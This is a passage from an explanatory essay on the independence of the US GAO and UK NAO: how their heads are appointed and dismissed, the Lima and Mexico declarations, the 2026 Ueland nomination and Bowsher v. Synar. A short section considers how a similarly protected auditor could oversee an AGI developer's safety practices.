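# Legislative audit offices with long fixed terms, and whether the same protection could work for an AGI developer's auditor

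## What a legislative audit office is

A legislative audit office is a public body that audits the executive branch and reports to the legislature. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for the United States Congress, and the National Audit Office (NAO) does it for the UK Parliament. One person leads each office for a single long term, which is fifteen years for the Comptroller General at GAO and ten for the Comptroller and Auditor General at the NAO. Such offices exist because ministers and agency heads spend the money that the legislature approves, and they also keep the records anyone else would need to judge how well they did.

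### Three parties and six levers

An auditor has a reason to soften its findings if the body it audits chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it. Even without a bribe or a threat, an auditor that expects to lose the next engagement over a harsh report may accept a weak explanation or move the worst finding to an annex. Outsiders will struggle to notice, because a lenient report on a badly run department reads much like an honest report on a well-run one.

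Legislative audit involves three parties: the auditor, the department or agency it examines (the audited body), and an institution that the audited body does not control (the outside body). The auditor depends on the outside body for its appointment, tenure or money, or has a duty to report to it. The outside body is Congress in the US and Parliament, chiefly the House of Commons, in the UK. In the Commons, the Committee of Public Accounts questions officials about the National Audit Office's reports, while the separate Public Accounts Commission approves the office's budget and oversees it. Neither country fully separates the auditor from the executive, because the President nominates the Comptroller General and the Prime Minister moves the motion to appoint the Comptroller and Auditor General.

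An audited body might influence its auditor in six ways. It could appoint someone lenient. It could dismiss an auditor who proves strict, and the threat of dismissal can influence even an auditor who is never dismissed. It could apply the same pressure less openly by not reappointing the auditor when a term ends. It could cut the auditor's budget to reduce the number of audits without disputing any findings. It could use its control of records to lead an honest auditor to a wrong conclusion. Finally, it could delay a report's publication until the report no longer matters.

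An auditor's insulation is the set of legal and practical barriers that stop the audited body from punishing or rewarding the auditor. A long fixed term is one such barrier. It helps protect the auditor from dismissal, but it does not give the auditor access to files.

### What GAO and the NAO do

State auditors carry out two main kinds of audit. A financial audit tests a body's accounts. Auditors at Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) give an opinion on whether the statements are true and fair and, for most bodies, on regularity, meaning whether income and spending followed Parliament's intentions. A performance audit examines whether a body spent money economically, efficiently and effectively. The British term is value for money, which the NAO's *Who we are* defines as the optimal use of resources to achieve the intended outcomes.

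A body can pass a financial audit and fail a performance audit. In the National Audit Office (NAO)'s *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the chair of its board, Fiona Reynolds, singles out a study of the asylum system. The auditors traced the dealings between several departments and local government, and found a system that was failing too many people and wasting time and money. Every department could have kept flawless accounts while this happened. Performance audit also leaves more to judgement. No accounting standard fixes how severely to describe a failing programme, so a nervous auditor has more room to be gentle. However bold its auditors are, the NAO does not question the objectives of government policy, only how well officials spent money pursuing them.

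The NAO has about 1,100 staff and had a net operating cost of £110 million in 2025-26. In that year it certified 413 sets of accounts, published 61 value-for-money reports and supported 57 sessions of the Committee of Public Accounts. The National Audit Office's *Estimate memorandum 2026-27* (2026) gives a budget for 2026-27 of £112.9 million after £40.3 million of expected income, a cut of 1.5% in real terms. Some of the NAO's income comes from fees that the law lets it charge audited bodies for certain audits, such as those of bodies that operate commercially. The Public Accounts Commission approves the scheme of fees. An audited body can therefore pay its auditor without gaining influence over it, provided that someone else decides how much is due.

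GAO is about three times as large. Orice Williams Brown became acting Comptroller General when Gene Dodaro's term ended on 30 December 2025. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee the following April, Brown (2026) put GAO's staff for fiscal year 2026 at 3,353 full-time equivalents. Congress had appropriated $811.9 million, the same as the year before, and other receipts brought the total to $903.3 million. Brown asked for $860 million in appropriations for 2027, which would pay for only 3,210 staff because pay and other costs had risen while the budget had not.

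GAO's staff audit and evaluate federal programmes, investigate, and write auditing standards. They also give legal opinions and decide disputes over the award of government contracts. In fiscal year 2025 GAO issued 671 products, more than 450 legal decisions and opinions, and 1,833 new recommendations. One older recommendation shows how GAO relies on Congress to give its advice legal force. GAO advised Congress to let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury, to stop government payments to people who had died. Congress first allowed the sharing for three years and has since made it permanent. The Treasury credited the first year of sharing with finding, preventing or recovering $109 million of payment errors.

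Both offices publish estimates of the financial benefit of their work. The NAO counted £2.6 billion of financial impact in 2025, or £24 for every £1 of its net spending. GAO counted $62.7 billion of financial benefits in fiscal year 2025, or about $68 for each dollar of that year's budget. The offices calculate these sums themselves and count different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which is the better auditor. The figures are also weak evidence of independence. The NAO reports that government accepted, wholly or in part, 96% of its recommendations over six years, but one would expect that rate either from a persuasive auditor or from one that recommends only mild changes.

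### From 1866 to 2011

Auditing on a legislature's behalf is older than either office. The National Archives trace the first British example to 1830, when auditors began to check whether the Admiralty had spent money on the purposes for which Parliament had voted it. The *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act, 1866* extended that check to all civil departments. According to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011), the 1866 Act also merged the office of the Comptroller of the Exchequer, who had controlled the release of public money, with that of the Commissioners for Audit, who had examined the accounts afterwards. The new Comptroller and Auditor General did both jobs, which explains the double title.

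The 1866 protections insulated the auditor from the departments he examined but left the Treasury with several powers over his work. He examined departments' accounts on behalf of the House of Commons, and could lose office only for misconduct or at the request of both Houses. His salary came straight from the government's general fund, so ministers could not use an annual vote on it against him. Yet the Treasury appointed his staff and decided how a department should enter an item to which he objected. It also presented his reports to the Commons, and he could present one himself only if the Treasury missed its deadline. *Holding government to account* (Midgley, Murphie and Ferry, 2025) describes the auditor and the Treasury as natural allies, since both wanted to restrain spending departments. It quotes a senior Treasury official who likened the pair to "two policemen on the same force".

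Until 1921, a Comptroller of the Treasury and six auditors inside the Treasury Department settled the US government's accounts. The *Budget and Accounting Act, 1921* abolished those posts and gave their duties to a new General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which was independent of the executive departments. Its head, the Comptroller General, would serve fifteen years without reappointment and could lose the post only on grounds listed in the Act or by impeachment. He chose his own staff. He had the right to examine departments' records, except for one class of diplomatic spending, and had to tell Congress of every payment or contract that a department made in violation of law. The early office did far more bookkeeping than GAO does now. It settled every claim by or against the government, and the balances it certified were binding on the executive branch.

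British auditors gained comparable independence from the Treasury only with the *National Audit Act 1983*. The Act made the Comptroller and Auditor General an officer of the House of Commons, with complete discretion over how to do the job. The Prime Minister could propose a candidate only with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts. The auditor headed a new National Audit Office, appointed its staff, and had express power to examine economy, efficiency and effectiveness. The Act also created the Public Accounts Commission, made up of nine members of the Commons, seven of whom may not be ministers. MPs wanted the change because it would give them more control over government. According to Midgley and colleagues, ministers allowed it because they hoped the new office would help modernise public services.

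The head of the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) had no fixed term until the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* set one of ten years and ruled out a second appointment. Congress had adopted a single long term for the US equivalent ninety years earlier. The 2011 Act also made the NAO a legal entity with a board, which now has five non-executive members and four executives, according to the NAO's *Governance of the NAO*.

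### The Lima and Mexico declarations

State auditors set out what they think their independence requires at a 1977 congress in Lima, held by their international association, the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI). A "supreme audit institution" is INTOSAI's term for a country's highest public auditor. INTOSAI reissued the principles as *The Lima Declaration* (2019), which states that auditors can work objectively only if they are independent of the audited body and protected against outside influence. The declaration distinguishes external audit from internal audit, whose staff answer to the head of the department they examine. It also concedes that no state institution can be absolutely independent, because each is part of the state.

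A second congress, held in Mexico City in 2007, turned these ideas into eight principles, now published as INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019). They cover the legal framework, the security of the office's head, the breadth of the office's mandate, access to information, the duty to report, freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, follow-up on recommendations, and resources. The two declarations compare with the six levers as follows.

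| Lever | Lima, 1977 | Mexico, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Method depends on each country's constitution | A process that ensures independence from the executive |
| Dismissal | Constitution sets the procedure, which may not impair independence | A process that ensures independence from the executive; legal immunity for official acts |
| Reappointment | No rule | Independent process; terms long and fixed enough to remove fear of retaliation |
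| Money | Office may apply directly to whoever decides the national budget | Executive should not control resources; office may appeal to the legislature |
| Records | Access to all records on financial management | Timely and free access to all necessary documents |
| Publication | Yearly published report to parliament or another responsible public body | Office decides content and timing, and may publish after formal delivery |

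The Lima Declaration does not mention a long term. The later Mexico Declaration calls for a long fixed term but does not forbid a second one, whereas American and British law does. American and British law is weaker in another respect. The Lima Declaration calls for the basic guarantees to be in a country's constitution, but GAO and the NAO rest on ordinary statutes that a later legislature can amend.

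Under the Mexico principles, auditors should also be free from direction by the legislature, as well as the executive, when they choose what to examine. GAO doesn't fit this neatly, since Brown reports that requests and mandates from Congress take up at least 95% of its resources, although the principles do allow auditors to accept requests and carry out statutory duties. An auditor that relies on a legislature for independence from the body it audits becomes answerable to the legislature, which has its own interests.

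The declarations carry modest weight as evidence because auditors wrote them and have an obvious interest in their own independence. In 2011 the UN General Assembly encouraged member states to apply the principles, but its resolution, reprinted in INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013), was not binding. The Mexico drafters recognised that no audit institution met every one of their detailed provisions. The texts record a professional consensus about where the pressure on auditors comes from, but whether relieving it changes what they report is an empirical question.

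### The same problem at an AGI developer

An AGI developer is an organisation building artificial general intelligence, AI meant to match or exceed people across most intellectual work. If its management hired an auditor to check its safety practices, management would hold all six levers. It could dismiss the auditor after a harsh report, withhold money or staff time, or mislead the auditor with incomplete test records. Tying the auditor to an outside body is attractive because the protection would not depend on the auditor's courage or management's good intentions, but the model fits an AGI developer imperfectly. A legislature audits departments because they spend public money, and the Lima Declaration extends state audit to companies only where government holds a substantial stake or a dominating influence, or pays a subsidy. A developer that relies on private investment has no such duty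 to account to the legislature, so a new law or contract would have to provide both the outside body and its power over the company. Legislative auditors also do not review policy objectives, and an AGI developer's objective may be what outsiders most want examined.

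## How the auditor is appointed

An audited body that can choose a sympathetic auditor has little need of the other five levers, such as threats, budget cuts and missing files. Long terms and barriers to dismissal then work against their purpose, because they protect a lenient auditor as securely as a strict one. American and British law both let the head of the executive propose the auditor, and both try to limit that power by giving the opposition a part in the choice. The opposition's part is much stronger in Britain, and a nomination now before the US Senate shows how much this difference matters.

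### The American procedure

Before 1980 the President could nominate anyone as Comptroller General, subject only to a Senate vote. Congress wanted more say over who led an agency in its own branch (Katz, *Congress Needs to Change GAO Hiring Process*, 2010), so in 1980 it added a stage before the nomination.

When the post falls vacant, the law creates a commission to recommend candidates to the President. OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *31 USC 703*, lists its ten members: the Speaker of the House, the President pro tempore of the Senate (a largely ceremonial office that goes to a senior member of the majority party), the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's main oversight committee. The commission must recommend at least three candidates, and the President may ask for more. The President then nominates someone, a Senate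 committee holds a hearing and votes, and the full Senate confirms or rejects the nominee by simple majority.

The commission's partisan balance depends on the last election. If each party controls one chamber, each has five seats. If one party controls both, it has six seats and the other has four, because the Speaker and the President pro tempore both come from the majority. The statute does not require recommendations to have support from both parties.

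The statute also sets no date by which the commission must meet, and it leaves unclear how far a list binds the President. GAO's *Comptroller General* describes the President as selecting a nominee from the people recommended. *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office*, by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), says more cautiously that the President "should select", and historically has selected, someone based on the list. The statute only tells the commission to "recommend", and it has no provision for a President who nominates someone before the commission has recommended anybody.

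Custom filled that gap for forty-five years, but it rested on few precedents because the fifteen-year term makes appointments rare. The commission had completed its work only three times before Dodaro left. Two advocacy groups thought the procedure obscure enough that journalists needed a guide to it, the National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*.

### The British procedure

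In the UK, the monarch formally appoints the Comptroller and Auditor General, but only after the House of Commons votes for an address, a formal request to the Crown. Under the 1983 Act, the Prime Minister can move the motion only with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, who by custom is an opposition MP.

The chair's agreement provides most of the protection. A Prime Minister normally commands a majority in the Commons and can expect to win the vote, so the vote alone would be a weak check. But the Prime Minister cannot propose a name to the House until the chair, a senior opponent, has accepted it. The chair also cannot put forward a candidate without the Prime Minister.

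Most of the choosing happens before these formal steps. *Recruiting Heads of Supreme Audit Institutions*, an article in INTOSAI's journal, describes one appointment during the reign of Elizabeth II. The selection panel included the most senior Treasury official, who represented the government's interests, the outgoing Comptroller and Auditor General, and the chair of the NAO's board. The Prime Minister accepted the panel's recommendation and announced the appointment, and the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts publicly welcomed it. The committee then questioned the appointee about his experience and his plans for the office. This hearing was not part of the statutory process, but the committee thought Parliament would find it informative. The Prime Minister tabled the motion only after the hearing.

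The Treasury sits on the panel that helps choose its own auditor, which is a little surprising. This is tolerable because the panel only recommends a candidate, and an opposition chair who distrusted its choice could still refuse to agree to the motion. The outgoing auditor also has a seat, which creates a different risk that the office will keep choosing people who resemble those already running it.

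British law therefore gives one opposition politician a veto, while American law lets four or five suggest names. A British Prime Minister who wanted to install a close colleague would first have to persuade the chair. An American President needs only a majority of senators, who may all belong to the President's own party. But the British protection depends on one person. A chair who was careless or wanted a favour from the government could approve the Prime Minister's choice, and the opposition would have no other veto.

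### The vacancies of 1981, 1996 and 2008

The American commission has worked as its designers intended only once. Elmer Staats finished his term as Comptroller General in March 1981, soon after the new law took effect. Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats the House, which split the commission five to five. The commission voted to recommend eight candidates. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, describes the joint letter that the Democratic Speaker and the Republican Senate leader then sent to President Reagan. Reagan nominated one of the eight, Charles Bowsher, and the Senate confirmed him the same year.

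Bowsher's term ended in 1996, when a Democrat, Bill Clinton, was in the White House and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. The commission eventually formed, interviewed several candidates and deliberated for months without agreeing. The Republican members sent Clinton one list, the Democratic members sent another, and Clinton had his own. David Walker was on all three lists, so Clinton nominated him, and the Senate confirmed him more than two years after Bowsher left.

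Walker resigned on 12 March 2008, well before his fifteen-year term ended. The commission started work several months later and set up a website with instructions for applicants. Over two years it interviewed about 20 people, but its members again could not agree. In 2010 the Democratic majority sent President Obama its own list. A Republican list followed. Obama chose Gene Dodaro, who had been running GAO since Walker left.

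| Vacancy | Control of Congress | What the commission sent | Chosen | Time without a permanent head | Acting head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Divided | One list of eight names | Charles Bowsher | Less than a year | Milton Socolar |
| 1996–98 | Republican | A list from each party | David Walker | Just over two years | James Hinchman |
| 2008–10 | Democratic | A list from each party | Gene Dodaro | About two years and nine months | Gene Dodaro |

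Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles the nomination, points out that all three searches produced a nominee with support from both parties, which is the standard that matters here. Katz may still have been right to criticize the third search harshly while it was under way. Katz wrote that establishing the commission had taken seven months, that politics had permeated the search, and that the members had shown no interest in recruiting professionally on the basis of competence.

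Some of the credit belongs to divided government. Clinton needed a Republican Senate to confirm his choice, so he had good reason to look for a name on the Republican list. Obama's case is more instructive, because his party held the White House, both chambers and a majority on the commission, and he could probably have had a loyalist confirmed. He picked the acting head, who had worked for the federal government since 1973, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate and Trump on a collision course*. The law produced a long public search and a set of vetted alternatives, which would have made a partisan choice more embarrassing, but it did not compel Obama's choice, which still depended on his restraint.

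### Who runs the office in the meantime

Long vacancies would be dangerous if the President could fill them temporarily. At most executive agencies, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the President put certain officials into an empty post on an acting basis. A President who disliked the likely permanent candidates could stop looking and leave a trusted stand-in to run the agency.

That Act does not apply to GAO, as CREW's *The changing of GAO's guard* explains. The Deputy Comptroller General would normally step in, but that post has been vacant for decades, and filling it requires another commission, nomination and Senate vote. When both posts are vacant, the law gives the job to whichever GAO officer or employee the Comptroller General has designated, so only the outgoing head can name the acting one. Walker named Dodaro in 2008, and Dodaro named Brown, the current acting head, in 2025.

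The rule on who runs the office during a vacancy protects the auditor's independence, although it gets much less attention than the fifteen-year term. A President gains nothing by leaving the office empty, since delay only keeps someone the previous auditor trusted in charge for longer. This may also explain why Congress has shown little concern about vacancies lasting two years or more.

Acting heads are still more exposed to political pressure than permanent ones. They have no fifteen-year term, and those who want the permanent job need the President to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them. Dodaro was acting head for almost three years. There is no sign that this softened GAO's reports, but a single non-renewable term is meant to remove the incentive to please the people who control the appointment.

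### The nomination of Eric Ueland

The date when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would need a new head, the end of 2025, had been known for fifteen years. In January 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, urged Republican senators to make the search a priority. Its paper *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) warned that the Senate would sit for only 22 more weeks before the November election. In February, *Principles for Evaluating Nominees for Comptroller General of the United States* (2026) called the bipartisan commission process essential to finding someone with integrity, competence and fairness.

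Ten months passed without any visible search. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which investigates waste and abuse of power, found no sign that the commission had met. After Democrats won control of the Senate in November, effective January 2027, the process moved much faster.

On Wednesday 11 November, a federal holiday, Republican staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices to suggest candidates. Democratic aides told Krawzak that the deadline was 8 a.m. the next day. On Thursday the committee's Republican chair, Rand Paul, announced a hearing for 19 November. The notice named more than a dozen nominees for other posts, but for this one it listed only "a nominee to be Comptroller General". Political Wire's *Republicans Launch Late Effort to Install New GAO Leader* (2026) carries a report that the White House had not yet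 formally submitted a name.

The White House had almost certainly already settled on a candidate to head GAO. It had sent GAO the ethics paperwork for Eric Ueland, and POGO's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) cites reports that it did so before the commission's members had a chance to recommend anyone. President Trump formally nominated Ueland on Monday 16 November.

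Ueland is deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending. In September GAO had found that the administration illegally canceled $810 million without Congress's approval, one of several such findings against it. OMB's director, Russell Vought, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan". Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, calls the choice of a top OMB official unprecedented. That is slightly too strong if it refers to the job alone, because Staats had been deputy director of the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, when President Johnson nominated him to lead GAO in 1966. But Staats was a career official who had been deputy director under Presidents of both parties, while Ueland would come directly from an office in open dispute with GAO.

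#### The hearing and the committee vote

At the hearing on 19 November, Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*, 2026) and promised to oversee the administration he had helped to run. He also said he had hardly discussed his interest in the job with Vought.

Before the hearing, Peters had sent Ueland GAO's decisions on unlawful withholding of funds, but Ueland acknowledged that he had not reviewed them. He explained that he did not want to "prejudge" the decisions and that he had not been involved in many of the matters they covered. POGO took the word "many" to imply that he had been involved in some. Not wanting to prejudge is also a weak reason for not reviewing the decisions. GAO had already decided these cases, Ueland was asking to lead GAO, and he could have read the decisions without promising to uphold or reverse them.

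Two Republican senators had expressed doubts about Ueland. John Curtis of Utah had worried that he was too partisan for such a long and independent appointment. Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026) reports that Curtis changed his mind within a week because Ueland had given him clear commitments to uphold GAO's independence. Curtis added that he would use any oversight authority he had to make Ueland keep his word. That authority seems limited, because a Comptroller General is difficult to remove after Senate confirmation.

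Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, said on the night of the hearing that he would not let the Senate approve Ueland in a single vote on a package of nominees. On 1 December the committee approved the nomination eight to seven, along party lines.

#### Where the nomination stands

Tillis's refusal makes confirmation harder but does not defeat the nomination. Republican leaders dropped Ueland from the package of nominees after the committee vote. Senators must accept or reject everyone in a package together, which makes a controversial nominee easier to confirm. Ueland now needs separate time on the Senate floor in a session with only a few weeks left, and each senator must vote on him by name.

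On 2 December Tillis said he would keep blocking the nomination, and two days later he declined to let the Senate speed it through. He called the process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). As of 4 December the Senate had held no floor vote. If it doesn't hold one before this Congress ends in early January, the nomination lapses. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat due to take over the committee, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has also committed his party to a bipartisan process, as Heckman reports in *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (2026).

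#### How good is the defence?

Paul defended the process, saying Democrats had known about the vacancy for months. Each party had submitted its own list when the commission last made recommendations, he said, so Democrats "just need to make their list and submit it".

He is right about the lists. The parties failed to agree in 2010 and in the search before that. But both times the President received the lists before choosing, after a search with interviews and months of deliberation. In 2026 the request for names came with a deadline of less than a day, apparently after the White House had made its choice. If so, the lists could not influence the decision, and a candidate could not emerge from the overlap between rival lists, as Walker did in 1998. Walker has objected, arguing that circumventing the commission would undercut the appointee's credibility and GAO's effectiveness.

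Paul's complaint about delay has some merit, since Democrats held four of the ten seats and could have pressed publicly for a meeting much earlier. It applies more strongly to his own party, which held the other six seats and chaired both committees.

Ueland himself is easier to defend than the way he was chosen. He knows Congress well, having been Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee for four years and, earlier, chief of staff to a Senate majority leader. Tillis calls him a "wonderful human being". Someone with his experience might run GAO competently, and people sometimes surprise those who appoint them, particularly when they can never be reappointed.

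Two objections remain. The first is that Ueland helps lead OMB, whose spending decisions GAO has repeatedly found unlawful. As head of GAO, he would judge the legality of actions he had overseen. He would also be the only official empowered to take OMB to court on Congress's behalf, which Tillis has raised as a worry. The second objection is about loyalty. Tillis said he could not imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from "the people that put him there". Even if Ueland acted in good faith, friendship, gratitude or shared conviction could still influence him after a fifteen-year term had removed the fear of losing his job.

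By December Tillis had shifted his emphasis. In a report excerpted in Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026), he insisted that the problem was how the White House had picked Ueland, not Ueland himself. The two complaints are hard to separate, because a bipartisan commission exists largely to find out whether people outside the President's circle trust a candidate. Without one, senators had three days between the nomination and the hearing to assess someone who could hold the office until 2041.

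So far, one retiring senator, Tillis, has delayed the appointment through his use of the Senate timetable. The 1980 statute has had no direct effect. If the White House had started in June, with months of floor time available, Tillis's refusal to allow a package vote would have been little more than a nuisance.

### Taking the President out of the choice

The obvious remedy is to stop having the head of the executive nominate the person who audits it. When Dodaro left, the think tank R Street was already asking whether Congress should reform the procedure to suit a modern legislature. R Street's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* treats the President's role as a structural question about a legislative agency, separate from the merits of any one candidate.

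It is quite ordinary for a legislature to choose the head of a legislative agency, and Congress recently gave itself this power over the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after its buildings and grounds. The President used to nominate the Architect from names that a congressional commission recommended, much as with the head of GAO. Under a 2023 law, a commission of members of Congress appoints the Architect by majority vote, as Brudnick (2024) explains in *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments*. After the change, the President still appointed the heads of three legislative agencies with the Senate's consent, while Congress itself appointed the heads of three others.

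The same rule would have given GAO only limited protection in 2026. Republicans held six of the ten seats on the existing commission, a majority, so they could have appointed Ueland without any Democratic votes. The rule would have forced the commission to meet, and any one of the six could have blocked the appointment by refusing to join the others. But the six are mostly party leaders, who have more reason than a retiring senator to help a President of their own party. A President whose party controls Congress can therefore still influence the appointment without having a formal role in it.

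The Architect law also lets the commission's majority dismiss the Architect, as well as appoint one. That may suit an official who manages buildings, but an auditor under the same rule could lose the job whenever the majority party disliked a report.

Letting Congress alone choose the Comptroller General would also raise a constitutional problem. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the commission that enforced federal election law, because the Constitution prescribes how officials with such powers must be appointed. The Architect has few such powers, but the Comptroller General can sue the executive to make it release money, and litigation on the public's behalf was among the powers that concerned the Court. If Congress alone made the appointment, GAO might well have to give up its power to sue. It could keep auditing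 and reporting, since a legislature may gather information through people it appoints itself. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how useful the power to sue is in practice.

Changing the commission's voting rule looks more promising than changing who signs the appointment. If a recommendation needed seven votes out of ten, no party could make one alone under the present membership, and the opposition would have something close to the British chair's veto. The rule would also lead to more deadlock, and the commission failed to agree in two of its three searches even without it. But a long vacancy does less harm at GAO than at most agencies, because the outgoing head picks the stand-in.

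Even with that reform, a President could ignore the list, and a statute to bind the President would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Senate could instead act alone by adopting a rule against considering any nominee for Comptroller General whom the commission had not recommended, which is roughly what POGO asked the committee to do in Ueland's case. A later majority could repeal or waive the rule, but it would have to do so openly and before it knew whether the next President would be an ally.

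## Who can dismiss the auditor, and which powers that rules out

Under American law, a President acting alone cannot dismiss the Comptroller General. Congress has the power to do so, but on conditions so demanding that it has never used it. In Britain the power belongs to Parliament, with hardly any conditions. The American rule also limits the orders an auditor may give, because the Supreme Court has held that an official whom Congress can dismiss may not carry out the law. In June 2026 the Court ruled out the most obvious way around that limit.

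### Two American routes

The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* allows the Comptroller General to be removed by impeachment, or by a joint resolution after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A joint resolution must rest on one of five grounds: permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or "a felony or conduct involving moral ...". The Constitution sets the grounds for impeachment, which are treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanours.

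Some of the five grounds are fairly easy to check, but inefficiency is not. The statute does not define it, Congress would judge it, and an office that issues hundreds of reports a year will always have produced a few slow or clumsy ones. The list still has some force, because the statute allows a joint resolution "only" on those grounds. The 1921 Act was more emphatic, adding "for no other cause and in no other manner", but the lawyers who reorganised this part of federal law in 1982 dropped those words as unnecessary.

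The clause covers only the Comptroller General and the deputy, so a GAO employee acting as head, as Brown is now, has no express protection in that role.

Congress originally wanted to keep the President out of dismissals. Opinions in *Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 U.S. Supreme Court case, recount what happened. A 1920 bill would have let the two chambers dismiss the auditor by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. Woodrow Wilson vetoed it, objecting that Congress could neither limit the President's power to dismiss officials nor exercise such a power itself. Congress tried to override the veto and failed. The next year it replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which does go to the President, and the bill became law.

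### Counting the votes

The number of votes needed depends mostly on what the President wants. These are the minimum figures if all 435 House members and all 100 senators vote.

| Route | House | Senate | President | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution, President agrees | 218 | 51, or 50 and the Vice President | Signs | Any of the five in the statute |
| Joint resolution over a veto | 290 | 67 | Overridden | Any of the five in the statute |
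| Impeachment and conviction | 218 | 67 | No part | Treason, bribery, other high crimes and misdemeanours |

If the President objects, removal by joint resolution is harder than impeachment, because it needs 72 more votes in the House and the same number in the Senate. A resolution can cite "inefficiency", which is easier to allege than a high crime. That advantage may be small, though, since it is unclear whether anyone but Congress can decide what counts as an impeachable offence.

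If the President agrees, a bare majority in each chamber is enough to dismiss the auditor. This should worry an auditor of the executive, because the President heads the audited body and the President's party may supply the votes. The Senate has long required 60 votes to end debate on most legislation, which would give the minority party a way to stop such a resolution. But that is the Senate's own rule, and a majority of senators could change it.

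The same rule also protects an auditor whom the executive likes. If the Senate confirmed Eric Ueland and a later Congress thought him too close to the White House, it could dismiss him by joint resolution only if the President signed it or two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto. At first, that President would be the one who nominated him.

Congress has never removed a Comptroller General. Six people had held the post by 1986, and according to one justice in *Bowsher*, nobody had even threatened to remove any of them. Dodaro's more recent term is a modest test of the rule, because he spent his last eleven months under a President and a Congress of the same party, when the statute protects an auditor least. He left on the day his term ended.

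### The British rule

Under section 14 of the UK's 2011 Act, the monarch may remove the Comptroller and Auditor General on an address of both Houses of Parliament. The section lists no grounds for removal and requires no notice, hearing or special majority. The Prime Minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts before proposing an auditor, but the chair has no veto over removing one.

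A British government normally commands a majority in the Commons, so the vote there offers little protection. The House of Lords offers more, because no party has had a majority there since 1999, when most hereditary peers left, and many of its members belong to no party. A government that loses a vote on a bill in the Lords can usually pass the bill without their consent about a year later, but that procedure does not apply to an address to dismiss the auditor. The unelected chamber can therefore block a dismissal indefinitely. Ministers could get around the Lords only by publicly passing a new Act to change or abolish the office.

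The American auditor has stronger legal protection. A dismissed Comptroller General could at least argue in court that Congress had held no hearing or had no evidence of a listed ground. A dismissed British auditor would have no grounds for a challenge, because the Act requires no reason and British courts do not review proceedings in Parliament. In practice the difference has not mattered, since Parliament does not appear ever to have used its power either. The British auditor's protection depends heavily on the expectation that nobody would use the power to punish a critical report. That expectation has held for a long time, but a rule that still protected the auditor if it failed would be a stronger safeguard.

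### *Bowsher v. Synar*

In 1985 Congress tried to use GAO's independence for something well beyond auditing. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in the final year. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by too much, automatic spending cuts would follow, half of them from defence.

Under the Act, the directors of OMB and of the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, would each estimate the deficit and calculate the cuts programme by programme. They would send a joint report to the Comptroller General, who would review it, make his own judgement and report to the President. The President then had to order exactly the cuts that the Comptroller General specified. These would take effect unless Congress passed other savings in time.

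Congress chose GAO for this because its head was as close to a neutral official as Washington had. Neither party trusted the other's forecasters, and one supporter in the House wanted "a wall" that would take the decisions "out of the hands of the President and the Congress".

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. A union of Treasury employees also sued, because the Act had suspended cost-of-living increases for some of its members. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favour, seven to two, with Chief Justice Warren Burger writing for five of the seven.

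1. Congress may remove an official who executes the law only by impeachment.
2. An official obeys whoever has the power to remove him.
3. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by a route other than impeachment.
4. Under the 1985 Act, the Comptroller General executes the law.
5. The Act therefore gives Congress control over the execution of the law, which the Constitution does not allow.

Burger based the first premise on the Constitution's text and early practice. Under the Constitution, the President appoints senior officials with the Senate's consent, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. If Congress could dismiss the people who carry out its laws, it could write a law and then direct how officials applied it, which would merge two branches that the framers had separated.

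The second premise is about how people behave. Burger borrowed it from the lower court, which held that an official must fear "only the authority that can remove him", regardless of who appointed him. On this view, the Comptroller General will try to please Congress even if it never threatens him, because he knows it can dismiss him. The lower court called this "here-and-now subservience".

To support the third premise, Burger argued that Congress can remove the auditor against the President's wishes, because two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto of the joint resolution. He also thought the five grounds for removal were very broad, since inefficiency or neglect of duty could cover any number of "actual or perceived transgressions of the legislative will". He compared them with "maladministration", which the framers rejected as a ground for impeachment. James Madison had warned that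 so vague a term would leave officials serving at the Senate's pleasure.

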